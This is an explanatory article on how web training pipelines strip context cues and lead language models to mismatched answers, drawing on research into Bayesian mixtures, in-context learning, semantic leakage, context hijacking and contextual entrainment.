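# How overlapping contexts in web training data lead language models to mismatched responses

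## What is a mismatched response, and what does web text leave out?

A language model produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Most of the text it learns from comes from the web, where similar wording appears in very different settings, such as jokes, biographies, game rules and manuals for discontinued machines. A mismatched response is an answer that suits one of these settings when the user is in another.

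Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, illustrate the problem with four web pages about Tim Cook of Apple: a meme with the line "Tim doesn't cook anymore", a biography with the line "Tim Cook is the CEO of Apple", an interview and a financial report. People interpret a page according to what kind of page it is, usually without noticing, but a model in ordinary training receives all four as equivalent samples of text. Gao and colleagues argue that the model therefore lacks signals that would help it understand each page, and that it may later fail to produce the behaviour a task calls for, such as humour or accuracy. They offer the example as an illustration, not as an experimental result.

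### How training works

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Next-token prediction is the task of giving a probability to every token that could come next, and training repeats it over an enormous amount of text. Written out, the model estimates

P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

the probability of token xᵢ given the tokens before it. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. The formula has no separate place for who wrote the text, when, or whether they meant it. Such facts can affect the prediction only if the earlier tokens state them or give them away.

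Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. It produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given the first half of a recipe, for example, it will write a second half. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because its developers have published the data and code for every stage. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, compared with 100 billion in the next stage. They post-train the model first on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally with reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that pass a check.

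### From web page to training sequence

In 2011, a player on a survival game forum might have asked how to cure poison, and another might have replied that drinking milk clears it at once. Out of context, the reply reads like first aid advice. Turning such a page into training data would remove much of what shows that it is about a game.

Olmo 3's web text comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive with data going back to 2008. According to *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* (2026), the archive offers its crawls as raw server responses, extracted metadata and extracted plain text. The raw response still has nearly everything, including the page's address, the time of capture, and the HTML that determines where a browser puts the menu, the thread title, each player's name and each reply.

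Ettinger and colleagues first ran a program called Resiliparse on 104 crawls, ending in December 2024, to separate the text from the HTML. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (Li, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) explains that this step removes unhelpful material such as navigation bars, hidden elements and visual styling. On the imagined page, though, the navigation bar identifies the subject as "Games > Survival > Status effects". Li and colleagues also observed that jusText, another common extractor, generally removes tables altogether, while Resiliparse sometimes merges their columns and a third program, Trafilatura, can lose the contents of cells. When they ran the same crawl through all three and applied identical filters, only 39% of the pages that passed did so under more than one program. The newer, model-based parser in *AICC* (2025) keeps formulas, code blocks and tables, so better tools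 can prevent part of this loss.

Older web data kept fewer headings. C4, a widely used early web corpus, kept only lines that ended in a full stop or similar mark, and Freeburg (2026), in *The Announcement Carries the Cue*, points out that this rule discards headings wholesale. Freeburg also found that deleting the chapter headings from twelve books made the prose after them harder to predict for all five base models tested, while removing only the formatting symbols and leaving the words made no measurable difference. This is some evidence that models use even a line as bare as "Chapter IV", though the effect was small, the texts were books rather than web pages, and the work is an independent researcher's preprint.

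Plain text can also lose track of who is answering whom, which a browser shows with boxes and indentation, and may keep only the order of the lines. The evidence for this is indirect. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) had language models sort web pages by format using only the address and the text. The models were uncertain when choosing between comment sections and discussion forums, and the researchers merged the two categories.

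Filtering then removes unwanted pages. Ettinger and colleagues dropped spam and adult sites by address, then pages of unsuitable length, pages full of symbols or internal repetition, and pages not in English. This cut 252.6 billion documents to 38.8 billion. The filter uses the address, so it is still available at this stage, and Gao and colleagues note that many finished corpora include it too. Standard training leaves the address out of the text, and they propose putting it back as a label in front of each document. Some collections keep fuller records. *RefinedGAW* (2026), a dataset of German academic web pages, includes addresses and capture details, but a model can learn from such records only if they are included in its training tokens.

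The publication date is harder to recover. *CORTEX* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) states that existing pipelines do not retain publication dates, and its comparison lists four well-known pipelines, FineWeb, DCLM, C4 and Nemotron-CC, as lacking metadata extraction. The comparison is meant to highlight the paper's own system, which does extract dates. The capture date is a poor substitute, because even news pages enter the archive after a variable delay, according to *Infini-News* (2026). For an old forum post, the delay can be years.

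Deduplication, the removal of repeated text, widens that gap. Ettinger and colleagues first removed exact copies, about two thirds of the collection, which left 12.8 billion documents. They then grouped near-copies and kept only the most recently crawled one in each group, so a post from 2011 may survive only in a capture from 2024. Both passes also remove the record that a text appeared in several places. For example, if a fan site and a page of jokes contain exactly the same text, only one copy remains, with one address.

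A further pass searched inside documents for repeated strings of 500 bytes or more and removed the repeats, keeping at least one occurrence of each. This removes text such as a forum's standing header, which gives its name and rules. Deduplication can also remove authors' names. *Dolma* (2024), which describes an earlier corpus in the same series, reports deleting repeated paragraphs and gives "the byline under all articles by the same author" as an example. A short byline would often fall under Olmo 3's 500-byte limit, but the procedure could still delete it if it stood between two longer repeated passages.

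That left 9.7 billion documents. Ettinger and colleagues sorted them by topic and estimated quality but not by format, so a strategy guide and fan fiction about the same game could be in the same group. Web pages make up 76.1% of the tokens in the final training mixture. The rest come from scientific papers, code and other sources.

The last step is packing, in which the developers join documents end to end and cut the result into equal pieces. They do this because documents vary in length, but training runs on sequences of a fixed length, 8,192 tokens in Olmo 3's main stage. Web documents in the Olmo 3 pool average about 840 tokens, so a sequence has room for nine or ten of them. A special token usually marks the boundary between documents, as *SkyLadder* (2025) describes. But the cuts fall wherever a sequence reaches its fixed length, so the second half of a long satirical article can open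 a new sequence while its headline and first paragraphs are in the previous one.

The joined documents can also affect one another. Under causal masking, which is standard, the model predicts each token from all the earlier tokens in the sequence, including those from other documents, as *Analysing The Impact of Sequence Composition on Language Model Pre-Training* (2024) states. The advice about milk may come right after the end of a tax guide. Freeburg found no setting that separates documents in the released scripts for Olmo 3's main stages, though the scripts for its later long-document stage have one. By contrast, Gao and colleagues blocked the model from using neighbouring documents in all their experiments, and the pipeline in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) does the same.

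### Contexts, cues and overlap

A text's context is the real setting it came from: its source, genre, date, place, language, speaker and purpose. A context cue is anything in a document, or in a prompt (the text that a user gives the model), that indicates its context. Addresses, dates and thread titles are cues, and so are vocabulary and tone, which the pipeline mostly leaves alone. A model can still learn that the milk post is about games if the post mentions hit points or respawning, but it has very little evidence of the context if all that remains is "drink milk, it clears poison right away".

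A mismatched response is an answer that would suit another context in which similar words occur, but not the user's. Suppose a parent whose child has eaten some unknown berries types "how do I cure poison?", and the model recommends a glass of milk because similar passages in its training text continue that way. That answer is correct for someone playing a video game in which milk cures poison. The prompt is part of the problem, because it mentions neither a child nor a game.

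How often this could happen depends partly on what else the corpus contains. Cross-context density is how much similarly worded text in a corpus comes from different contexts. If 95 of the 100 passages closest to a prompt come from medical sites, the density around that prompt is low. If 40 come from medical sites, 35 from game forums and 25 from novels, it is high. This is a working definition, and the corpus studies above don't provide a standard measure of it. Measuring it would first require deciding what counts as similar wording, and where one context ends and the next begins.

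Wettig and colleagues come closest. They sorted a web corpus of 200 billion tokens into 24 topics and 24 formats and asked how much a page's topic reveals about its format. Their measure is normalized mutual information,

NMI(T; F) = 2I(T; F) / (H(T) + H(F)),

where I is the information that topic T and format F share, and H is the uncertainty in each. A value of 0 means that topic reveals nothing about format, and 1 means that each fully determines the other. The result was about 0.10. Knowing that a page is about health therefore says little about whether it is a tutorial, a news item or a forum thread, and that is the kind of variety that could make cross-context density high. The figure concerns topics, though, and two pages can share a topic without sharing any wording.

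Wettig and colleagues also used a clustering program to group the pages by similarity of content, and the groups followed topic (0.46) much more closely than format (0.13). A density measure based on that kind of similarity would be good at finding pages about the same topic, but it would need another way to distinguish formats, such as jokes and manuals.

### Other kinds of wrong answer

Many wrong answers about poison have nothing to do with mixed-up contexts. For example, the model might recommend a medicine that has never existed. That is an invented fact, and it would be wrong in any context in the training text.

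Missing knowledge is information the model has not learned. Olmo 3's web training data ends in December 2024, so it cannot contain the answer to a question about a food recall in 2026. The model may respond that it lacks the information, or it may produce an answer anyway.

An error in retrieved documents starts outside the model. Many assistants run a search and add the results to the prompt before they answer. If the search returns the game forum and the assistant repeats the forum's advice accurately, the error came from the search, even though the parent sees the same bad answer.

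A response is mismatched if it would be right in some other setting and text from that setting led the model to it. The first condition is often easy to check, but the second seldom is. The categories also overlap. A model trained on little text about an uncommon plant poison may draw on text about games instead, so that missing knowledge produces a mismatch. An assistant may also treat a relevant but satirical search result as news. The answer alone does not show which context it came from. "Drink milk" could equally come from an old book of household remedies meant seriously, which would make it a mismatch of date instead of genre.

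## What does a model learn when the same words have different continuations?

In Britain the first floor is the one above street level, but in the United States it is usually the one at street level. If a user types "My flat is on the first floor. How many floors above the street is that?", the right answer is one for a user in Leeds and none for an American. Web text contains both usages, and a model that learns from it ends up with a probability for each answer.

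### The mixture formula

Let x be the prompt, y a possible continuation and c the context that a passage came from. Imagine collecting every passage in the corpus that begins with x and sorting the passages by context. A share p(c|x) of them belongs to context c, and within that group a share p(y|x,c) continues with y. Adding up the groups gives the share of all the passages that continue with y:

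p(y | x) = Σ_c p(y | x, c) p(c | x).

The probability of an answer is the average of its probability in each context, weighted by how probable that context is given the prompt. By Bayes' rule, the weight p(c|x) for context c and prompt x is proportional to p(c), how common the context is in the corpus, multiplied by p(x|c), how often text from that context contains the words of the prompt. A rare context can still get most of the weight if the prompt uses vocabulary typical of it.

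So far this is only bookkeeping about a corpus. A model comes to reproduce it because of the loss, the penalty that training tries to make small. If the model gave probability q(y|x) to the token that really came next, the loss on that token is −log₂ q(y|x) bits. That is 0 for a probability of 1, 1 bit for a probability of one half, and more for smaller probabilities. The average over the collected passages is

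Σ_y p(y|x) (−log₂ q(y|x)) = H(p) + D(p‖q).

H(p) is the entropy of the real continuations, which measures how much they vary. D(p‖q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. Training can't change the entropy, so the loss is lowest when q equals p, the mixture p(y|x) above. Overconfidence raises the loss. If 80% of the passages continue with "none", a model that assigns "none" a probability of 80% has an average loss of 0.72 bits, compared with 0.92 bits for a model that assigns it 95%.

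Any model that matches the frequencies will behave as if it had weighed the contexts, whether or not it contains a list of them. Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, prove the corresponding result for sequences from sources with hidden parameters: the Bayesian average over possible sources is the only predictor that minimises expected loss. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, write the same decomposition for unlabelled text, with an unknown grammar as the context, and use it to analyse an experiment on labels.

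As *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) puts it, these results concern what training should produce at the population level, meaning with unlimited data. In practice, most prompts longer than a sentence don't occur in the corpus, so there are no passages to count and the model has to extrapolate from similar ones, which it can do badly.

### The first-floor flat

Suppose 80% of the text about first floors is American and always gives the answer "none", while the other 20% is British and always gives "one". A model trained on this text would give the British answer a probability of 20% when the prompt has no cue to the context.

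The word "flat" is a cue that a text is British, because Americans usually write "apartment". Suppose it is 15 times as likely to appear in British text as in American text. Before the cue, the odds (the ratio of the British probability to the American one) are 20/80, or 0.25. The cue multiplies them by 15 to give 3.75, which is a probability of 79%, so the less common British usage is now more likely than the American one.

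Suppose the model has learned the cue too weakly, so that "flat" multiplies the odds by only the square root of 15, about 3.9. The odds become 0.97, and the British answer gets a probability of 49%. Suppose instead that the model uses the cue fully but 95% of the text is American. The odds start at 5/95, the cue raises them to 0.79, and the British answer gets 44%.

The 80% figure is made up, but real pretraining data leans in the same direction. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) compares American and British spelling and vocabulary in six open pretraining corpora and describes a structural bias towards American English.

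The answer a user sees also depends on how the software chooses from the model's probabilities. It can sample at random, so that an answer with a probability of 20% appears in about a fifth of attempts, or it can always choose the most likely answer.

| Case | Probability of the British answer | British user's result with random sampling | British user's result with the likeliest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
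| No cue, 80% American text | 20% | wrong 80% of the time | always wrong |
| "Flat", fully used | 79% | wrong 21% of the time | always right |
| "Flat", square root only | 49% | wrong 51% of the time | always wrong |
| "Flat", fully used, 95% American text | 44% | wrong 56% of the time | always wrong |

Always choosing the most likely answer turns a gap of two percentage points into a wrong answer every time. It still makes fewer mistakes overall than random sampling if users resemble the corpus. Of the people who ask the question with "flat" in it, 79% mean the British usage, so always answering "one" fails the other 21%. Random sampling fails 33%, because it sometimes gives British users the American answer and American users the British one. The users who get the wrong answer when the model always says "one" are all Americans who write "flat", and asking again won't help them.

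A good assistant could avoid the choice by asking which country the user is in, or by giving both answers. The formula allows this, since a clarifying question is also a continuation. But a base model will produce such questions only about as often as they appear in similar text, so this behavior has to come mostly from post-training.

### What the missing context costs

How much does the model lose by not knowing the context? Take two ideal predictors, of which one knows only the prompt and the other also knows the context. Their average losses are the entropies H(Y|X) and H(Y|X,C), where the capital letters stand for the continuation, prompt and context as they vary across the corpus. The difference is

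H(Y|X) − H(Y|X,C) = E[log₂ (p(y|x,c) / p(y|x))] = I(Y;C|X),

where E means the average over the corpus. The last term is the conditional mutual information between continuation and context, which is how much knowing the context would still reveal about the continuation after the prompt has been read.

The loss is zero if the prompt already identifies the context or if the contexts agree, as when British and American pages both continue "the capital of France is" with "Paris". A high cross-context density therefore causes no loss by itself. Loss arises only when different contexts continue similar wording differently.

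In the flat example, the context fully determines the answer, so the loss equals the remaining uncertainty about the context. That uncertainty is 0.72 bits before the cue is taken into account. It is 0.74 bits for prompts that contain "flat", because a 79 to 21 split is slightly closer to even than an 80 to 20 split. The cue changes which context is more likely but doesn't make the prompt less ambiguous. Averaged over all prompts, though, a cue can't add uncertainty. If 30% of British prompts and 2% of American ones contain the word, a prompt without it is a little more likely to be American than before, and the average falls from 0.72 to 0.62 bits.

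A larger model can't get below I(Y;C|X) with the same prompts and the same corpus, because the missing information isn't in the input.

### Real ambiguity and unused cues

A wrong answer to the user in Leeds can have two causes. The first is ambiguity. Some Americans also write "flat", and nothing else in the prompt distinguishes them from British writers, so even a perfect model of the corpus assigns the American answer a probability of 21%. The second is that the model fails to use a cue in the prompt, as when it assigns the British answer 49% although the corpus supports 79%. This failure adds 0.27 bits of loss to the unavoidable 0.74. Training can remove the extra 0.27 bits if the network is large enough and sees enough examples.

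Feder and Urbanke's experiments include a small example of such a failure. They trained transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, on sequences made from 16 different symbols. Each symbol stood for a pair of hidden values. The table linking symbols to pairs changed with every sequence, but each sequence contained enough evidence to work it out. After 1,024 symbols, a Bayesian predictor that worked out the table had an excess loss of 0.038 bits over a predictor given the exact source, compared with 0.124 bits for a Bayesian predictor that ignored the pairs. Two-layer networks reached only 0.143 and 0.134 bits in two runs, no better than ignoring the pairs. Eight-layer networks with more training reached 0.040 bits on sequences containing the same information.

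The two causes can look almost identical from the outside. In the table, 49% comes from a weakly learned cue and 44% from a corpus with more American text, and a model that always takes the likeliest answer replies "none" in both cases. Better training could raise the 49% to 79% but couldn't raise the 44%, because that model already matches its corpus perfectly. To raise the 44%, the user would need to supply another cue or the developers would need to change the mix of text. Comparing the odds with and without the word "flat" in the question can distinguish the cases, because adding the word raises the odds by a factor of 3.9 in the first and 15 in the second. Anyone able to count the word in the corpus would know that the factor should be 15.

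The 44% also shows that a model may match web text perfectly and still be poor at predicting what its own users mean. The user in Leeds is British however much of the text is American. If a British letting agency puts the model on its website, nearly all its customers will mean the British first floor, so the model's starting odds will be wrong for almost all of them.

*Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (2023) proposes estimating ambiguity by generating several clarifications of a question, adding each to the question in turn, and calculating the mutual information between the clarification and the answer. With "in Britain" and "in the United States" as the clarifications, the result is close to I(Y;C|X). But the calculation uses the model's own probabilities, so it can't cleanly separate the two causes. If the clarifications settled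 the answer and were weighted by the model's own probabilities, the estimate for the model with the weakly learned cue would be 1.0 bits of ambiguity, while the corpus has only 0.74.

### Inferring the context from several clues

Real prompts usually contain more than one clue. If the clues are independent within each context, their factors multiply. Suppose the user in Leeds also mentions a letting agent, which is also 15 times more likely in British text. The odds rise from 0.25 to 56, giving the British answer a probability of 98%. Even a model that uses only the square root of each factor would give it 79%, so a longer prompt can make up for weakly learned clues.

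Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, used this accumulation of evidence to explain in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt without any change to its weights. In their example, the prompt states that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, then begins a sentence about Marie Curie. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, continues with "Polish", although nobody trained it specifically to learn from examples. According to *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey of such explanations, Xie and colleagues were the first to interpret this ability as Bayesian inference.

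In their theory, the author of each document first draws a latent concept θ, which then governs the whole text. "Latent" means that the text never states it. A biography, for example, tends to move from name to nationality to occupation. The concept sets the transition probabilities of a hidden Markov model, a process that moves between unobserved states and produces a token at each one. A model that predicts such documents well has to work out the concept from the opening sentences. Its prediction is the mixture formula with concepts as the contexts:

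p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) p(concept | prompt) d(concept).

A prompt full of examples doesn't look like an ordinary document. Biographies don't jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues asked whether the right concept, θ*, still gets the most weight when the prompt consists of n examples, each k tokens long, separated by a delimiter such as a line break. The evidence multiplies the weight of a rival concept θ, relative to θ*, by exp(n·rₙ(θ)), where rₙ(θ) is the average log-likelihood ratio per example. This corresponds to the factor for "flat" in the floor example. If every example makes the rival 15 times less likely, the factor is (1/15)ⁿ, which soon becomes negligible as n grows.

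The unnatural joins between examples can point the wrong way, so the evidence inside each example has to outweigh them. The condition is

Σⱼ KLⱼ(θ*‖θ) > ε_start + ε_delim, with j running from 1 to k.

The left side adds up how strongly each token of an example distinguishes the correct concept from the rival, on average. The right side is an upper bound on how misleading the start of an example and the delimiter can be. Xie and colleagues prove that if the inequality holds for every rival, the most likely output becomes the correct one as the number of examples grows without limit. If the inequality fails for some rival, that rival must make predictions similar to the correct concept's, and under further assumptions the remaining error shrinks as the examples get longer.

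The proof assumes that the model fits the pretraining distribution exactly, that the delimiter does not strongly favour a wrong concept, and that the examples start roughly as text after a delimiter starts in pretraining. It also assumes that θ* is among the concepts in the pretraining data and allows every step between hidden states. Most of these assumptions are doubtful for web text. For instance, a row of bullet points, used as a delimiter, is probably more likely in a manual than in a novel. If θ* must be among the pretraining concepts, examples can only select a context that the model has already learned.

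To test the theory, Xie and colleagues generated 1,000 artificial documents, about 10 million tokens, from five concepts. They trained small networks on these documents and then tested them on prompts with up to 64 examples. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. It didn't rise when all the training documents came from one concept, or when the transitions between tokens were random, which suggests that the improvement depended on the mixture of concepts. It also didn't rise when the prompts came from concepts absent from training.

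Some of the results go beyond the theory. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens, transformers of 12 and 16 layers had the same validation loss, 1.33, but the 12-layer model was 81% accurate and the 16-layer model 85%. Reordering the same four examples could change accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. In some settings, a prompt with no examples did better than one with a few, and Xie and colleagues suggest that the unfamiliar layout of the examples initially interfered with the model's predictions.

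Feder and Urbanke measured what happens when a prompt doesn't fit anything in training. They trained networks on sources in which each symbol combines two independent parts, then shuffled the symbols' labels so that they could no longer be split the same way. In theory, an ideal Bayesian predictor would have an excess loss of 2.24 bits per symbol however long the sequence became. After 1,024 symbols, the network's excess loss was 2.31 bits per symbol, and the Bayesian predictor's was 2.30 on the same sequences. Feder and Urbanke expect language models to have a similar lasting excess loss on text unlike their training data, but this is an extrapolation from networks with at most 26 million parameters.

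### How closely do language models follow the formula?

Small networks trained on artificial data can closely match a Bayesian mixture. Feder and Urbanke mixed three families of sources without revealing which had produced a sequence, and four-layer networks came within about 0.005 bits of the Bayesian mixture after four symbols. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) also reports a transformer that behaved like a Bayesian mixture and, after three or four examples, performed almost as well as a predictor with full knowledge.

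The main criticism of the view that in-context learning is Bayesian comes from tests on large language models. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) starts from data whose order doesn't matter, such as repeated flips of a biased coin. A Bayesian predictor for such data must satisfy the martingale property, which means that its prediction stays the same on average after it generates more flips itself, because those flips contain no new information. Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2, Mistral and several GPT models. Given 50 real flips, most models satisfied the property over the next 25 generated flips, though GPT-4 often didn't. Deviations were more frequent over 100 generated flips. In a similar test with numbers from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these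 models isn't Bayesian.

They also examined how fast each model's uncertainty shrank as the number of real flips grew. For Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, it shrank more slowly than it would under Bayesian inference. They compared this with fractional posteriors, which weaken the evidence by raising its likelihood to a power below one. The square-root case in the floor example is a fractional posterior with a power of one half.

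Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that exact Bayesian behaviour fails, but argue that the failures matter for prediction only as much as they increase the loss. They gave two Qwen2.5 models 256 random zeros and ones and compared each model's next prediction with a Bayesian one. The excess loss was 0.020 bits for the smaller model and 0.011 for the larger, after a small adjustment that prevents probabilities of zero. That is far less than the 0.27 bits lost to the weak cue in the floor example. But the test was easy because it supplied 256 pieces of evidence of the same kind, whereas a user's prompt may contain only one telling word.

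In another coin experiment, *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) found that models mostly update correctly and that their errors come mainly from badly calibrated starting beliefs. In the floor example, the error would be more in the initial 20% than in the factor of 15. *BayesBench* (2026) gave models one flip per turn for 100 turns. The models' predictions usually moved in the right direction, but smaller models often stayed too close to the middle and larger ones frequently became too confident, so a model can either underuse a cue or overuse it.

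The formula is still a useful standard of comparison, even if no large model matches it exactly. It is hard to apply to web text because, unlike with a coin, nobody knows the true p(c|x) for an ordinary prompt.

### A mountain with two heights

An observation from around the start of 2025 shows such a mixture in deployed models. Older sources give the height of Mount Bartle Frere, the highest mountain in Queensland, Australia, as 1,622 metres, but a 2016 survey using satellite positioning measured 1,611. Both figures remained on the web, and some government sites still had the old one. The prompt "The height of Mount Bartle Frere, in metres, is" therefore has two well-documented continuations, and the relevant context is the date of the source.

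OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a late member of the GPT-3 family, generated the number in several tokens. After "1" and a comma, it gave "611" a probability of 75.3% and "622", from the old figure, 23.7%. Always choosing the most likely token would never have produced the old figure, while random sampling would have produced it in about a quarter of attempts. These percentages needn't match the shares of web pages with each figure, because filtering and deduplication change how often a page counts and the model had also gone through post-training. OpenAI hasn't published the training data, so outsiders can't check the shares directly.

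The newer GPT-4o assigned a probability of 99.3% to the current figure, 1,611 metres, and 0.7% to the old one, 1,622 metres. In 500 random samples, it gave the current figure 494 times and the old one six times. But when the sentence "There is $1,622 in my bank account" came before the same prompt, the probability of the old figure rose to 67.9%. That sentence has no bearing on the mountain or on the date of any survey, yet it changed the odds by a factor of about 300, twenty times the effect of "flat" in the invented example.

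## Why do irrelevant words and sentence patterns pull answers toward the wrong context?

To explain why the bank balance changed GPT-4o's answer about the mountain, it helps to start with how a network processes text.

### One network for every context

A transformer turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) called its embedding, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a further step transforms each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the network compares the vector at the final position with a vector for every token in its vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Adding 1 to a token's logit multiplies its probability relative to any other token by about 2.7, if the other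 token's logit stays the same.

The model uses one set of weights, the numbers that training adjusts, for all contexts. "Poison" starts from the same embedding in a first aid leaflet as on a game forum, and training on forum posts changes weights that the network also uses for the leaflet. The layers have to distinguish the two uses using the surrounding words. If they do so incompletely, a state called entanglement, an association learned in one context also affects answers in another.

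Overlapping vectors make it harder for a model to distinguish contexts. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues point out in *Do LLMs dream of elephants (when told not to)?* that a space with d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular vectors, and that embeddings usually have fewer dimensions than the vocabulary has tokens. Some embeddings must therefore overlap, so a component that responds to one token will also respond a little to others.

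Jiang and colleagues examined which embeddings overlap in a one-layer transformer trained on artificial data. Each token had m hidden yes-or-no concepts, in the way that "Paris" might have "is a capital" and "is French". If D(t, t′) is the number of concepts on which two different tokens disagree, the trained embeddings e(t) approximately followed

e(t) · e(t′) ≈ b − a D(t, t′), with a > 0.

The dot product on the left measures overlap, so tokens that shared more concepts overlapped more. This overlap is often useful because what a network learns about one capital city can help it with another. But it can also lead the network to apply an association where it doesn't belong.

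The overlap is well demonstrated in this small network. In released models, researchers have shown that irrelevant text changes answers and that interfering with attention can reduce the effect. It is still a conjecture that overlapping contexts in web text created the associations behind this effect, because the studies of these models' internals didn't trace any association back to training documents.

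### Semantic leakage

If a prompt says that a man likes yellow and continues "He works as a", GPT-4o completes it with "school bus driver". In *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) call this semantic leakage, where an irrelevant word in the prompt influences the meaning of the answer. Another of their prompts describes a woman who gets cold feet before speaking and stays at home the next day because of an injury. The prompt stops before naming the injured body part, and GPT-4o adds "ankle". That answer would suit a text about real feet, but the prompt used "cold feet" as an idiom.

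Gonen and colleagues wrote 109 test prompts and paired each with a control. For example, they put "He likes koalas" in front of the control "His favorite food is" to make a test prompt. They then used three automatic measures of similarity to judge which of the model's two answers was closer in meaning to "koalas". A pair scored 1 if the test answer was closer, 0 if the control answer was closer and 0.5 for a tie, and the average over all pairs was the leak rate. A word with no influence would give a rate of 50%. They ran each prompt ten times at each of four temperatures, which control how random the sampling is.

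All 13 models, from the GPT and Llama families, leaked on all three measures, with rates between 61.2% and 85.5%. Two annotators who didn't know the study's purpose also compared the answers, and their judgements gave leak rates of 71.8% for GPT-4o and 66.7% for the instruction-tuned Llama 3 70B. GPT-4o leaked at similar rates when the prompt was in Chinese or Hebrew, and even when it began in one of those languages and ended in English.

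Instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests, made leakage worse. These are the leak rates under one of the automatic measures, BERTScore:

| Model | Base model | Instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 66.8% | 72.6% |
| Llama 2 13B | 70.4% | 71.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | 71.9% | 75.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 69.6% | 78.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 71.6% | 76.3% |

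The difference was statistically significant for every pair except Llama 2 13B, and the other two measures differed in the same direction. Gonen and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that instruction tuning may reward answers that are specific and seem informative, such as "eucalyptus leaves" rather than "pizza". They found that the Llama models leaked most when they always chose the most likely token, so the leaks often came from the models' top-ranked tokens rather than from random sampling.

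The 50% baseline probably makes leakage look more abnormal than it is. Neighbouring sentences on the web are usually about related things, so a perfect model of web text would also score above 50%. A writer who mentions koalas just before naming a man's favourite food may well be setting up a joke. Gonen and colleagues compare many of the leaked answers to children's stories, where a koala lover might really eat eucalyptus. Some leaked answers may therefore be true mismatched responses, which fit a joke or a children's story instead of the question, but the score can't separate these from answers caused only by overly strong word associations. The prompts were also chosen because they seemed likely to cause leakage, and the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the rates don't show how often current assistants give ordinary users a worse answer.

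### Context hijacking and associative memory

GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris". If the true sentence "The Eiffel Tower is not in Chicago" comes first, the model outputs "Chicago", the city that sentence rules out. Jiang and colleagues call this context hijacking.

Researchers tested GPT-2, LLaMA-2-7B and two versions of Google's Gemma on CounterFact, a set of 21,919 prompts that each have a true and a false answer. They counted how often a model gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one. This happened much more often when they put a misleading sentence before each prompt, such as "Do not think of Guam" before one about the Eiffel Tower. Repeating the sentence up to five times increased the effect. The instruction-tuned Gemma handled "not" to some extent, but the added sentences still misled it. The false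 answer didn't have to appear in the sentence, since mentioning "France" could push a model towards "French".

Jiang and colleagues propose that language models behave partly like an associative memory, which retrieves a stored item from partial clues. In their artificial task, a network has to recover an answer y from its context alone. The researchers fill the context with other tokens, choosing token t with a probability proportional to exp(−D(t, y)/β). The distance D(t, y) is smaller when t shares more concepts with y, so such tokens are more common, and β controls how quickly the probability falls with distance.

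They prove that a one-layer transformer can make the error as small as desired if the context is long enough. In the proof, attention gives every token in the context equal weight. A part of the network called the value matrix then gives each candidate answer the score

score(y) = Σᵢ αᵢ, summed over the tokens i that differ from y in exactly one concept,

where αᵢ is the share of the context that token i takes up. In other words, the candidate with the most close relatives in the context wins. Suppose a context of ten tokens contains four close relatives of "Paris" and three of "Chicago". Paris wins by 40% to 30%. Adding three more relatives of "Chicago" makes the shares 31% and 46%, so Chicago wins. A "not" in front of them would make no difference, because the score only counts.

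Networks trained on the task learned something similar. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the trained value matrix with the one from their proof, accuracy didn't fall significantly. When they mixed tokens from two answers' contexts, the network moved towards the false answer as the share of tokens from that answer's context grew. This resembles the mixture of contexts in the previous section, except that the memory ignores how the clues fit together. Extending this to real language models is an analogy, and it has a gap because a memory that ignores word order can't account for the instruction-tuned Gemma's partial success with "not".

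### Repeated words

Irrelevant text can distract a model even when it has no association with the question. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, found that language models raise the probability of almost any word that has already appeared in the prompt, an effect they call contextual entrainment. They put different text in front of questions built from a dataset of simple facts. For example, a question about the colour of a mango's flesh came after a statement about bananas, a statement about the capital of Canada, or a single random word such as "Promotion". They then measured the logit of the word that the added text had introduced.

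That logit rose in all three conditions in all five models (GPT-2 XL and four Llama models). Before the added text, the word typically had a probability between 0.001% and 0.1%, and the text could multiply this by 10 to 100. Even after a hundredfold increase, a word that starts at 0.001% will almost never appear, so entrainment changes the answer mainly when the repeated word was already a likely alternative. The outdated height of Mount Bartle Frere was a likely alternative, and the bank balance repeated its digits. Niu and colleagues didn't test GPT-4o, but the jump fits the pattern they describe.

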